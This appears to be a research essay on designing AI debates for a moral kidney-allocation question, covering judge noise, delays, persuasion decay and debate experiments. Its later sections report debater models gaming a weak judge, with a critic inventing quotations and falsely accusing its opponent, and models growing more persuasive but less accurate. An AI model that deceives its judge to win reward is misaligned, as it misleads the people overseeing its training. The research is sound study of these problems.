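Political scientists have long disagreed about unstable answers. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, Converse (1964) compared Americans' answers to the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many people switched sides, and answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart. He concluded that on some issues a large part of the public had no opinion and answered more or less at random. Such answers became known as non-attitudes.

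Achen (1975) reanalysed the same interviews in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*. He assumed that each person had a real position, which the survey measured with error. Once he corrected for the error, people's positions were very stable. He attributed most of the error to vague questions.

A debate designer would need a different remedy under each account. If the judge has no view about kidneys, asking her repeatedly only produces more random answers, and she needs information or time before her verdict is useful. If she has a view but the question measures it badly, clearer wording and repeated questions should both help. The reversal rate alone can't distinguish these cases, because some people would change sides in either one.

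Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, applied Converse's idea to the ratings that developers use to train language models. In one public dataset, they found 44 cases in which the same person rated an identical exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated an exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. The team classified 57% of the cases as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences, which are answers that people assemble on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. The inconsistencies on value-laden material were mostly constructed preferences. However, the classification relied partly on whether the material gave anyone a reason to have a view, so it can't settle the argument between Converse and Achen.

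In Ghafouri and colleagues' second dataset, people who were less consistent across similar prompts rated prompts as less harmful, by about 13 points on average. Removing the most inconsistent people, as a developer might, reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers interpret this as a bias towards permissive judgments among inconsistent raters, but it could partly be an effect of the scale, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

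### Separating noise from change with three rounds

With only two rounds, a correlation of .66 could mean that people changed their minds or that their answers were noisy. Heise (1969) showed in *Separating Reliability and Stability in Test-Retest Correlation* that a third round can separate change from noise. The idea is that noise lowers every correlation by the same factor, however far apart the rounds are, while real change builds up over time.

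Call the correlation between the first and second rounds r12, and so on. Each correlation equals the reliability of the answers (the share of their variation that isn't momentary noise) multiplied by the stability of people's underlying views over that interval. If stability from round one to round three is the product of the stabilities over the two shorter intervals, those terms cancel and leave

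reliability = r12 × r23 / r13

The table applies this to three sets of invented correlations.

| r12 | r23 | r13 | Reliability | Stability of views, round 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .66 | .66 | .66 | .66 | 1.00 |
| .66 | .70 | .60 | .77 | .78 |
| .66 | .70 | .46 | 1.00 | .46 |

The first row shows pure noise and resembles the pattern Converse found. In the last row, all the movement is real change. The middle row has both noise and real change. In that row, 77% of the variation in answers reflects something lasting, and the underlying views also drifted. The three rows can't be told apart from r12 alone.

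The method assumes that answers are equally reliable in every round and that the noise in one round is unrelated to the noise in the next. Both assumptions may not quite hold for moral questions. Rehren's participants became more consistent with repetition, as the average correlation rose from .67 between the first two rounds to .74 between the last two. If people remember their earlier answers and repeat them, noise carries over and the method counts it as a lasting view. Correlations also don't reflect changes that affect everyone equally. If a debate moved every judge two points towards the patient who has waited longer, all three correlations would stay the same, so the designer also has to check the averages.

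### Slips in a two-sided verdict

The kidney judge gives a choice between two patients and not a rating, which allows a simpler calculation. Suppose each judge leans towards one patient, but on any occasion has a probability e of slipping and naming the other. Two verdicts by the same judge will differ when exactly one of them is a slip. The baseline reversal rate d, measured with nothing new between the two verdicts, is therefore

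d = 2e(1 − e)

In Rehren's dilemmas d is .14, so e is about .076, or about one slip in every thirteen verdicts. The fit is approximate because those dilemmas also allowed "Neither". The 14% reversal rate can't be compared directly with the 6% to 20% instability in the kidney experiment, which counts departures from a person's usual answer and so is closer to e. By the formula, a judge who departs from her usual answer 20% of the time will give different verdicts on 32% of pairs of occasions.

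Now suppose that judges read a debate between their two verdicts, and 25% of them reverse. Let c be the share who really changed their minds. Judges who changed will show it unless exactly one of their verdicts was a slip, which happens with probability d. Judges who didn't change will appear to have done so with the same probability. The observed rate is c(1 − d) + (1 − c)d, which gives

c = (observed rate − d) / (1 − 2d) = (.25 − .14) / (1 − .28) ≈ .15

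Of every 100 judges, 25 reverse their verdicts, and about 13 of those reversals are real changes of mind while 12 are noise. In total, about 15% of judges change their minds. Subtracting the baseline from the reversal rate would give only 11%, which is too low because slips also hide some real changes. The designer can estimate how many judges change their minds but can't tell which ones.

The estimate depends on several assumptions:

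- Nobody really changes their mind between the two baseline verdicts. If some do, d is too high and c comes out too low.
- Slips on different occasions are independent. A judge who remembers her first answer and repeats it makes the baseline look too steady. If the debate then frees her from that answer, her ordinary noise will count as a change of mind.
- The slip rate is the same for both patients, and the debate doesn't alter it.
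- Judges who really change are no noisier than the rest. They may well be noisier, since people near the borderline are easier to move. If their own baseline reversal rate were 30%, the same results would imply that about 28% had changed.
- The baseline comes from the same question, the same interval and similar judges. Reversals ranged from 6% to 20% even among Rehren's six dilemmas, so a figure borrowed from another experiment won't do.

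Sampling error also makes c uncertain. With 100 judges each in the debate and baseline groups, the 95% range for c would run from roughly 2% to 29%.

A third verdict, again with nothing new to read beforehand, can help check whether the debate changed minds or only made verdicts more erratic. If the slip model is right, about 7 in every 100 judges, or 7 of the 25 who reversed, will switch and then switch back whether or not the debate changed anyone's mind. If the debate changed nobody's mind and only made verdicts more erratic, we would expect half or more of the 25 to switch back. The slip model also helps explain why people who reversed in Rehren's study were so likely to do so again. When all reversals come from slips, half of the people who switch will return to their first answer the next time.

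### Averaging one judge's answers

Noise differs from one occasion to the next, so a designer can reduce it by combining several answers from the same judge. In *Measuring the Crowd Within*, Vul and Pashler (2008) had people guess facts such as the percentage of the world's airports that are in the United States, and then guess again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. Averaging helped more when people made the second guess three weeks later, presumably because the first guess influenced it less. In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) got a larger benefit by asking people to assume their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and then make another.

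Both experiments had correct answers to compare with the averages. In the kidney case, a designer can only assume that a judge's answers vary around some typical answer of hers, which may or may not match her reflective verdict. If the gap between the two is b and the noise in a single answer has variance v, the expected squared error of the average of k independent answers is

b² + v / k

Averaging more of a judge's answers reduces the noise but not the gap between her typical rating and her reflective one. Suppose she rates the younger patient's claim on a 100-point scale, her typical rating is 60, her reflective rating would be 40, and the noise has a variance of 144. The expected squared error is 544 for one answer and 436 for the average of four. More answers bring the error closer to 400, the square of the 20-point gap, but cannot bring it below that.

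With two-sided verdicts, the designer can ask three times and take the majority. If the slip rate is 7.6%, this cuts the chance of recording the wrong leaning to about 1.6%. If the slip rate is 40%, the chance only falls to 35%, so repetition helps least on close cases, where verdicts are least stable. Repetition also doesn't correct for prejudice, because a prejudiced judge will give the same verdict all three times.

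## Waiting before judging

Asking a judge the same question again shows how much her verdict moves by itself. Designers who delay a verdict hope that the extra time will also improve it. Suppose the judge reads the kidney debate on Monday and gives no verdict until the following Monday. Four things could happen to her in between:

- Her feelings subside. One debater described the younger patient's small children, which upset her on Monday and no longer does.
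- She thinks about the arguments. On Thursday it occurs to her that neither debater asked how reliable the doctors' forecasts were.
- She forgets the arguments, or remembers one side's better than the other's.
- She drifts back to the view she held before the debate.

A judge's verdict may change during a delay because she thinks more about the case, calms down, forgets some of what she heard, or drifts back toward the view she held before the debate. Only thinking is plainly reflection. Calming down may help her see the case more clearly, but pity or anger can also be a response to something that matters. Forgetting removes information that a reflective verdict requires, and drifting back leads to roughly the verdict she would have given without a debate.

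### Two minutes with an argument

Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) reported what looked like good evidence that a short wait makes people reason. They gave 142 people from a Harvard study pool a story about an adult brother and sister who have consensual sex, written to leave out the practical harms people usually cite against incest. Participants then read either a strong or a weak argument defending the couple. The strong argument was that disgust at incest evolved because inbreeding harms children, so it is no reason to condemn a couple who use contraception. The weak one was that the couple were adding to the love in the world. Some participants rated the couple's behaviour immediately, and others had to wait two minutes first.

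The strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one, but only among those who had waited. A designer would hope for this pattern, because it meets the test that judges should respond more to better arguments. But the effect was small, with the combination of time and argument strength accounting for about 4% of the variation in ratings that the other factors left unexplained.

Herec, Sýkora and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment twice with students in the Czech Republic. They described the results in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, which has the same main title as the original paper. They preregistered both attempts, recording their plans before collecting the data. In the first, 347 students read the story on their phones after lectures and rated the behaviour from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). The average ratings below come from *Reflektování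 a usuzování v morálním rozhodování*, the team's Czech report on that attempt.

| Time to reflect | Weak argument | Strong argument | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.37 | 2.52 | 0.15 |
| Two minutes | 2.23 | 2.37 | 0.14 |

The strong argument had the same tiny advantage with or without the wait, and the team could not distinguish that advantage from chance. In the second attempt, with 717 students, the strong argument had a detectable but very small effect, which was again no larger after the two-minute wait.

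The story may have been a poor test for these students. About 65% of those in the first attempt chose one of the two lowest ratings, and Herec and colleagues point out that the original participants had found the behaviour much more acceptable. They suggest that their students were less liberal and had firmer views, which a two-minute pause could not change. If so, a pause only helps people whose minds are already fairly open. The team concludes that the effect either doesn't exist or depends on the setting or the people, and a designer shouldn't count on it.

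The other experiment in the original paper reported that people gave more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas, favouring saving the greater number, after working through puzzles with tempting wrong answers. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, describes a later attempt that did not reproduce this result.

### Waiting after reading, and waiting with nothing to read

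Corral and Rutchick (2023) separated the effect of waiting from the effect of reading arguments. They used two versions of the trolley problem. In the switch version, a person can divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, and most people approve. In the footbridge version, the person has to push a large man into the trolley's path to save the five, and most people disapprove.

One experiment had about 1,000 online participants, and an exact repeat had about 1,000 more. Some participants answered straight after reading the case. Others waited two minutes first, with nothing more to read. The rest saw nine arguments against the usual answer and ticked the ones they were considering. Some of this last group answered straight after the arguments, some waited two minutes after the arguments before answering, and some waited two minutes before seeing the arguments.

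Waiting with nothing to read made no detectable difference to judgments of either version, just as the forced pauses described earlier barely changed judgments about knowledge and language. The arguments lowered approval of flipping the switch, especially when people had two minutes to think afterwards. In the repeat experiment, the average rating was 3.73 for people who waited after the arguments, compared with 4.34 for those who answered immediately and 4.27 for those who had waited beforehand. The first experiment showed the same pattern less clearly. On the footbridge version, none of the groups differed reliably.

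This is the best evidence available that a few minutes' delay can lead people to use an argument. It suggests putting the pause after the debate rather than before it. However, every argument in these two experiments opposed the usual answer. If people had become better at weighing arguments, some of them might have concluded that the nine arguments were poor. Corral and Rutchick could observe only that the arguments persuaded people more, which would also help a debater with a bad case.

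In an earlier pair of experiments, Corral and Rutchick showed some people arguments for both sides, as in a debate, but with no delay. Approval of the switch also fell, even though people ticked more arguments for the usual answer than against it (2.0 versus 1.6 on average in the second experiment). Opinions about the footbridge did not change. So both a debate and a delay may change judges' minds more easily when their first reaction is weak.

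### Letting anger subside

Most of the evidence on cooling off comes from a bargaining experiment called the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. People often reject very small offers, even though they lose money by doing so.

In *Let me sleep on it*, Grimm and Mengel (2010) had 168 students in Maastricht play the ultimatum game once for €10. Half of the responders decided as soon as they saw the offer. The other half filled in a questionnaire for about ten minutes between seeing the offer and deciding. No one who decided at once accepted an offer of €1, while 66% of those who waited did. For offers of €2, acceptance rose from 16% to 75%. The delay had no clear effect on acceptance of larger offers.

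These differences are very large for a ten-minute delay, but they rest on few decisions, because each group had only 42 responders and only some of them received low offers. The proposers also knew in advance whether the responder would have to wait, and those who expected a delay tended to offer slightly less.

Responders may have accepted more often because they were less angry, or because they had thought about the money. Grimm and Mengel used three questionnaires: one with trivial questions such as people's favourite colour, one with problems like those in intelligence tests, and one about social justice. The results did not detectably differ between questionnaires. If responders had needed the time to think about the offer, the intelligence-test problems should have distracted them. This suggests that they accepted more often because their anger faded, but the group was so small that,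 split three ways, only very large differences would have been detectable.

Other studies had mixed results. Bieleke, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2017) cite a second experiment in which a compulsory pause made people accept more offers, and one in which time pressure made them accept fewer unfair ones. But in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, a large internet experiment, a 24-hour delay reduced rejections only when players were dividing lottery tickets for several large prizes. When they were dividing cash, rejections were more common to begin with and remained so after a day.

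It is also unclear which of the two answers is better. Someone who gives up €1 to punish an insulting offer may be acting on a principle about fairness that she would endorse at any time. Ten minutes later she may no longer be angry enough to act on it. Grimm and Mengel themselves ask why, if the delayed decision reveals what people really want, people under no time pressure choose differently at first. Neuroscientists have similarly disagreed about whether the brain regions involved in self-control restrain an impulse to reject low offers or an impulse to grab the money. Grimm and Mengel think their results favour the first view.

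The kidney judge has no money at stake and nobody has insulted her, so a cooling period matters mainly if the debaters have tried to upset her. A designer worried about emotive language can test its effect by giving some judges a transcript that mentions the small children and others one that doesn't, then checking whether the gap between the two groups' verdicts shrinks after a wait. A smaller gap would show that the effect of the language had faded, but not whether the children ought to count.

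### When each side speaks, and when the judge decides

Delay also affects which debater has the advantage, as Miller and Campbell (1959) showed in *Recency and Primacy in Persuasion as a Function of the Timing of Speeches and Measurements*. They rearranged the transcript of a damages trial so that each side's case formed a single block. They then varied which side came first, whether a week passed between the two sides, and whether another week passed before people gave their opinion.

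| Gap between the two sides | Gap before the verdict | Who gained from the order |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Neither |
| None | One week | The side heard first |
| One week | None | The side heard last |
| One week | One week | Neither |

Miller and Campbell explained the results through forgetting, which is fast at first and then slows down. If people hear the two cases a week apart and decide straight after the second, the later case is still fresh while the earlier one has faded. After another week both have faded, and the difference between them is much smaller. When people heard both cases together and decided later, the side heard first gained. To explain this, Miller and Campbell assumed that the first side makes a slightly stronger lasting impression, which only shows once the other side's case is no longer fresh.

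Forgetting is an incomplete explanation. If people's opinions depended on what they remembered of a message, those who remembered more should have been more persuaded. The early experiments that measured both memory and persuasion, including Miller and Campbell's, found surprisingly little evidence of this. People may keep the conclusion they drew from an argument after forgetting the argument.

In a debate, a delayed verdict can therefore differ from an immediate one just because the delay has changed the order effect. Suppose the younger patient's advocate always speaks first. A week's wait might move judges towards the younger patient even if none of them reconsidered the case. The designer can guard against this by having each debater speak first for half of the judges in every group. They should also avoid spreading a debate over several days, because a judge who reads the opening case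 one week and the reply the next will tend to favour the reply.

Chong and Druckman (2010) found a similar advantage for recent messages in politics. *Dynamic Public Opinion* reports two experiments on how people respond to competing messages that arrive at different times. In the first, which The Journalist's Resource summarises, they asked 1,302 people about the Patriot Act, the US surveillance law passed after the September 2001 attacks. Opposing messages cancelled each other out when people saw them together, but when the messages came days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had decayed.

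The exceptions were people who evaluated each message carefully as it arrived. Their opinions were more stable, and they gave extra weight to the earlier message. Psychologists distinguish between people who keep a running opinion and adjust it as they read, and people who form an opinion when asked, from what they can recall. Running opinions last longer. A designer could encourage them by asking the kidney judge to rate each argument as she reads it. Her verdict a week later would then depend less on her memory of the transcript, but she might also settle on a patient during the opening speech and discount the later arguments.

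A judge can also remember one side of an exchange better than the other. Suppose one debater claims that the younger patient would gain twenty-five years, and the other shows that this figure comes from much healthier patients. A week later, the judge may remember the figure but not the objection, and the claim would then influence her more than it did before the delay. Psychologists call this a sleeper effect, in which a message becomes more persuasive over time because people remember it but forget their reason for distrusting it. The effect is hard to produce in the laboratory, and persuasion fades with time far more often.

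### How much AI persuasion survives

Both debaters are AI systems, so it matters whether AI persuasion fades. In Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), 2,190 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. A language model then argued against that theory over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction had not detectably faded two months later.

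In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 77,000 people in the UK who talked with language models about political issues. When they followed up a month later, 36% to 42% of the initial change in opinion remained. So AI persuasion sometimes lasts and sometimes largely fades. It is hard to know why, because the two experiments differed in many ways. Perhaps people who give up a factual belief after seeing specific evidence against it have little reason to return to it, while people with a political opinion keep meeting arguments on both sides. The kidney question is closer to a political issue than to a conspiracy theory, so a designer should probably expect much of the change to fade.

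Suppose the judge rates the younger patient's claim at 60 out of 100 before the debate. A rating above 50 means she would choose the younger patient. The debate lowers her rating by 20 points to 40, so she chooses the patient who has waited longer. If 40% of that change remains after a month, her rating is then 60 − 8 = 52, and she chooses the younger patient again. Her rating has mostly returned to where it was before the debate, but to someone who sees only the two later verdicts, she seems to have had second thoughts.

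One can use the same figures to estimate how much fades in less time. If the effect decays at a constant rate and 40% is left after 30 days, the share left after t days is

0.4^(t/30)

which is about 97% after one day and 81% after a week. These are probably overestimates, because persuasion, like memory, usually fades fastest at the start. Research on campaign advertising, for instance, has found that most of its effect disappears quickly, while a little of the effect of presidential advertising lasts at least six weeks.

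### Lasting and being right

A change of verdict can last without being reflective. A judge may hold a stable verdict that she hasn't examined, after a debate as well as before one. If a debater had convinced her with an invented statistic that nobody later corrected, she would have had no reason to go back on her verdict.

In the conspiracy experiment, the evidence that people had changed their minds for the better came from a professional fact-checker rather than the two-month follow-up. The fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims by the model as true and the other as misleading. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A model trained only to produce lasting changes of mind could learn to use false claims that people remember well.

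A change in a judge's verdict can fade even if it wasn't a mistake. A judge may follow and accept a good but complicated argument about how hospitals should compare years of life with years of waiting, then return to her old verdict a month later because she can't reconstruct the argument. The verdict she gave just after hearing it would then be closer to her reflective one. If the designer trains the reward predictor only on verdicts that last, debaters will learn to prefer simple, memorable arguments, whether or not they are the best ones.

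### Minutes, a night or a week

A pause of a few minutes adds little time, and the judge will have forgotten almost nothing by the end of it. The evidence that it improves moral judgment is weak, but if the designer wants one anyway, Corral and Rutchick's results favour placing it after the last speech. An unrelated task during the pause would distract the judge from whatever upset her, but it would also interrupt any thinking. Distraction may also have effects of its own, though the evidence is slight. Corral and Rutchick describe an earlier experiment in which people who did an unrelated task for three minutes were more willing to approve of pushing the man off the footbridge than people who answered at once. Their own two-minute waits, which didn't include a task, did not have this effect.

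Waiting overnight gives the judge more time to calm down and think, and she should still remember most of the debate, so it seems the most sensible delay for a judge who will not see the transcript again. But this conclusion is based on how memory works, because the only overnight experiment discussed here was about bargaining, and even there the delay helped only when the prizes were large.

After a week, the judge has had a chance to reconsider, but she has also forgotten a good deal. She may have read about transplants or asked her family what they would do. The designer can learn whether she thought about the case only by asking, and it helps to ask what she thought about and whom she talked to before showing her anything. More judges will also fail to return after a week, and if some dropped out because the debate bored them, the rest would no longer be comparable with a group that had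 read no debate.

The designer must also decide whether to tell judges that a second question is coming. A judge who expects it has a reason to keep thinking, but she may also memorise her answer or search for a hospital's official policy.

A judge who doesn't see the transcript again has to rely on her memory for the second verdict. Rereading it puts the arguments back in front of her, but it also exposes her to the same emotive language, and her verdict is again an immediate response to a debate. A neutral summary could remind her of the arguments without that language, but whoever writes it influences the verdict by choosing which arguments to include. Letting her reread the original is usually safer, with the speaking order reversed if each speech makes sense without the one before it.

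A judge who sees her earlier verdict can easily repeat it, which would spoil any estimate of how many judges changed their minds. But if the study's designer hides it, the judge can't explain a change she doesn't know she has made. The designer can get most of the benefit of both approaches by hiding the earlier verdict until the judge has given her second, then showing her both and asking which she stands by and why.

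### Three groups that separate thinking from forgetting

To learn what a week's delay does, a designer needs at least three randomly assigned groups of judges, who all give one verdict on the first day and another a week later. The first group reads only the description of the two patients. The second reads the debate on the first day and sees only the description a week later. The third reads the debate on the first day and again before the later verdict.

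The table shows invented percentages of judges who choose the patient who has waited longer. The last two columns show alternative outcomes. In one, judges forget the debate during the week, and in the other, they think it over and decide that it misled them.

| Group | First day | A week later, if they forget | A week later, if they reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debate | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Debate, no rereading | 60 | 48 | 48 |
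| Debate, with rereading | 60 | 60 | 48 |

A designer who ran only the group that doesn't reread would see a fall from 60% to 48% whether people had forgotten the arguments or rejected them. The rereading group distinguishes the two cases, because the arguments should sway people again if they had only forgotten them, but not if they had rejected them. The group without a debate shows whether opinion would have moved anyway, for example because of a newspaper story about transplants that week. It also gives the baseline reversal rate.

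Real results will be less tidy, partly because some judges will forget while others reconsider. A designer would also need about 270 judges in each of the two debate groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 48% and 60% in the later verdicts.

Even a clear result in the last column has other possible explanations. Judges who were upset on the first day may have calmed down, and a familiar story about small children may not upset them again. Or they may have noticed something simply because they read the transcript twice. An extra group that rereads the debate immediately, before giving any verdict, would test whether a second reading is enough without the week's wait. To distinguish thinking from calming down, the designer can borrow the idea behind Paxton, Ungar and Greene's experiment and give half of the judges in each group a version of the debate in which one side's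 main argument is clearly weaker. If the judges used the week to think, the difference between the strong and weak versions should be larger in their later verdicts than in their first ones. If they only calmed down, there is no particular reason for that difference to grow.

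## Adding rounds of rebuttal

A rebuttal round gives a judge new arguments, while waiting gives her more time with the ones she has already read. In the kidney case, the advocate for the older patient might claim that the younger patient can safely wait for the next kidney. If nobody answers, this is a strong reason to favour the older patient. But in a rebuttal round, the other debater can point out that the younger patient's rare blood type makes another match unlikely for years. A reply can also raise a consideration that neither opening speech mentioned, such as the hospital's promise to every patient on the list that waiting time would count.

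Extra rounds also have drawbacks. They make the transcript longer, and debaters who run out of new points may repeat old ones or turn to rhetoric. One debater also has to speak last, and the other can't reply to that speech.

### Who gets to answer whom

With simultaneous turns, both debaters write each round at the same time and see only the earlier rounds, so the first round contains no rebuttal. With sequential turns, the second speaker reads the first speaker's speech in each round before writing its own. In a debate of n rounds, each debater has n − 1 chances to reply, except that the second speaker in a sequential debate has n.

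This extra reply may explain why the model judge favoured the second speaker in Carro and colleagues' experiment on moral dilemmas. Each pair of models held 290 sequential debates, and in five of the six pairs the second speaker won far more often than chance. Each model opened half of its debates, so differences in skill between the models can't explain the pattern.

The choice of sides might explain some of it, though. The first speaker chose which answer to defend, and the second had to take the other. Before choosing, the first speaker read a description of the judge, which the team had written to clash with that model's own views. The description was false, because the team had told the real judge to be objective. But the first speaker often picked the answer that the described judge would prefer, and so argued against its own view. The same experiment found that models were more persuasive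 when they defended their own views, so the second speaker may often have had the easier side.

A designer can avoid this problem by assigning the sides at random and letting each side speak first half the time. Suppose the advocate for the patient who has waited longer wins 60% of debates when speaking second and 48% when speaking first. Speaking second then raises the advocate's win rate by 12 percentage points, and the average of 54% is a fairer measure of that side's performance.

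Order effects are easier to handle with simultaneous turns, because the designer can show some judges one debater's speech first in each round and show other judges the reverse. With sequential turns, this swap would put replies before the speeches they answer. Simultaneous turns don't completely solve the problem of the last word, because both final speeches go unanswered and either debater can save a dubious claim for the end. The designer could forbid new factual claims in the last round.

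### Experiments with human judges

The first results were discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues published two papers in 2022 whose titles give their findings: *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* and *Two-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. Humans both wrote and judged the arguments.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports a better result with questions from the same reading test. The debaters had read a long science-fiction story and could quote short passages from it, while the judges had to rely on the debate. The 19 participants included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% of the time after consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer. Debates were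 also about a third shorter than consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage.

After simultaneous opening statements, the debaters took turns for as many rounds as the judge wanted. These longer exchanges may not explain the improvement, because the study also used skilled debaters and gave judges no access to the story beyond the quotations. A debate can help such judges just by showing them evidence they couldn't otherwise see. That benefit matters less in the kidney case if the judge already has the medical facts.

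The judges' mistakes are better evidence that a reply can help. In 33% of them, the judge had ended the session after a single round or immediately after changing her preferred answer, so nobody could respond to her final reasoning. We can't tell how much harm this did without also knowing how often judges who stopped early were right.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters, again with a story the judges couldn't read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after three rounds of debate, compared with 78% after consultancy. The team read the transcripts of every debate a judge got wrong. In 67% of them, the debater with the correct answer chose its quotations poorly, and in 26% it didn't respond adequately to its opponent. Debaters often repeated quotations from earlier rounds instead of finding new ones,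 and another round won't fix that unless the debater has something new to say.

Judges in some of these debates could also ask the debaters questions after each round, but this didn't make their verdicts more accurate. When 16 of the judges answered a survey earlier in the project, none said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful. Khan and colleagues did not test longer debates with human judges, so nobody knows whether extra rounds would have helped the judges.

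### Experiments with model judges

Khan and colleagues varied the number of rounds with language models as judges, using 400 questions and up to six rounds in which the debaters argued simultaneously. The weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, became significantly less accurate after two rounds, while the stronger one, GPT-4-Turbo, stayed about as accurate throughout.

The researchers suggest that the debater with the wrong answer becomes more persuasive as the rounds go on, but another of their results is evidence against this. They had the debaters draft 16 versions of each speech and used GPT-4-Turbo to pick the most persuasive. In later rounds, it rated the wrong side's drafts as less likely to win. Perhaps the weaker judge couldn't keep track of a long exchange, a possibility the team also mentions.

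*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested rebuttals on programming problems and logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, and a second model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of debaters and judges. In those three, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time, and the rebuttals didn't measurably change how well it judged. In the other two pairings, debate didn't help, with or without rebuttals.

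Rebuttals may have added little because the critic's opening speech had already given the judges what they needed. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw that speech became about as good as the critic at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In this format, the critic sees the proposed solution before speaking, so even the shortest debate includes one round of criticism. The experiment therefore shows that further replies were unnecessary, but not that a judge can do without any reply.

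The results also depended on whether judges checked what the critic said, so more speeches won't help a judge who only summarises them. In the successful pairings, judges nearly always worked through the problem themselves. In the other two, they worked through it much less often once a critic had spoken. One judge's rate fell from 67–82% in consultancy to 16–31% in debate.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* studied debaters trained on the judge's verdicts. A single model learned both to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, while a weaker model judged. The researchers compared debates that ended with the criticism to debates in which the solver could reply. In preliminary experiments with the normal judge, the reply brought no benefit. They then weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer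 than fifty words. With this judge, the reply kept verdicts more accurate during training, and the solver nearly matched the accuracy it had reached with the normal judge and no reply.

However, the debaters did not become more honest. Against the weakened judge, the critic learned to invent quotations from the solution and falsely claim that the solver had misread the problem. When the solver could reply, it used bold type, capital letters and accusations. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics than it had without the reply. In earlier trials with no word limit, critics wrote longer and longer speeches and won almost every time. The team then penalised speeches over a limit, which it varied between 50 and 150 words, although this left critics less room to explain subtle errors.

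The two papers' findings are more compatible than their headline results suggest. Both found that a further reply did little for a judge that could already use the criticism. The reply helped when the judge was too weak to check the criticism itself and the critic was learning to exploit that weakness. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* scored verdicts only on debates between models that had not trained against the judge. Those models had not learned bluffs that a rebuttal would need to answer, so the paper leaves open whether rebuttals are useful in training.

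The decline that Khan and colleagues found is also compatible with both papers. Debaters who speak simultaneously cannot answer each other until the second round, and the weaker judge's accuracy fell only after that round. The experiments support giving each side one chance to reply, but provide little reason to expect much from a third or fourth round.

### Strong opinions and contested questions

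Few judges could have cared much about the questions in any of these experiments. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose COVID-19, a subject on which people have strong views. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about it and 34 with sceptical ones. Each person judged whether claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones, before and after three rounds with AI debaters or an AI consultant. The researchers took the correct answers from scientific sources.

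Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, with consultancy. Judges with mainstream beliefs corrected a wrong answer in about 15% of sessions in both formats. But they switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of debate sessions. For these judges, an opponent helped mainly by preventing them from being misled. Sceptical judges improved in both formats, and the difference between the formats was too small to distinguish from chance.

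This result is encouraging, but it is a weaker test of overcoming prejudice than it first appears. Before the debates, the two groups were almost equally accurate (64.2% and 62.0%), so their general beliefs had little effect on how often they were right about specific claims. The team also recorded verdicts only before and after the full three rounds, so we can't tell which round changed judges' minds. Judges changed their answers in 24% to 28% of debates. Some of those changes were probably noise, but the study had no group that answered twice without reading any arguments, so we can't estimate how many.

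There is even less evidence on moral questions. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the model judge tended to give the same answer to a question whoever argued for it. Across the twelve sequential debates on each question, it gave its more common answer 86% of the time on average, compared with about 61% for coin tosses. The researchers take this as a sign that the judge's prior views played a large part. But some of the questions were easy, such as whether to make fun of a shopper who can't reach the top shelf, and a good judge ought to answer those consistently. Whether the consistency came from prior views or easy questions, extra rounds would have had little room to change the verdict.

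They also had another model, GPT-5-chat, compare individual arguments without knowing who had written them. It preferred the arguments that models had made against their own views, rating them clearer and better supported by evidence. Yet the models won less often when they argued against their own views. If GPT-5-chat graded the arguments well, the side that argues better doesn't always win a moral debate, so a designer shouldn't assume that the side that gains from an extra round has made the better case.

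The table shows how little of this evidence comes from people judging moral questions.

| Experiment | Judges | Known answers? | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | People | Yes | One turn or two; neither helped |
| Michael and colleagues | People | Yes | As many as the judge wanted |
| Khan and colleagues | People | Yes | Three |
| Rahman and colleagues | People | Yes | Three |
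| Khan and colleagues | Models | Yes | One to six; the weaker judge got worse after two |
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | Models | Yes | With or without rebuttals; almost no difference |
| *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | Models | Yes | With or without a reply; it helped only the weakened judge |
| Carro and colleagues | Model | No | Three |

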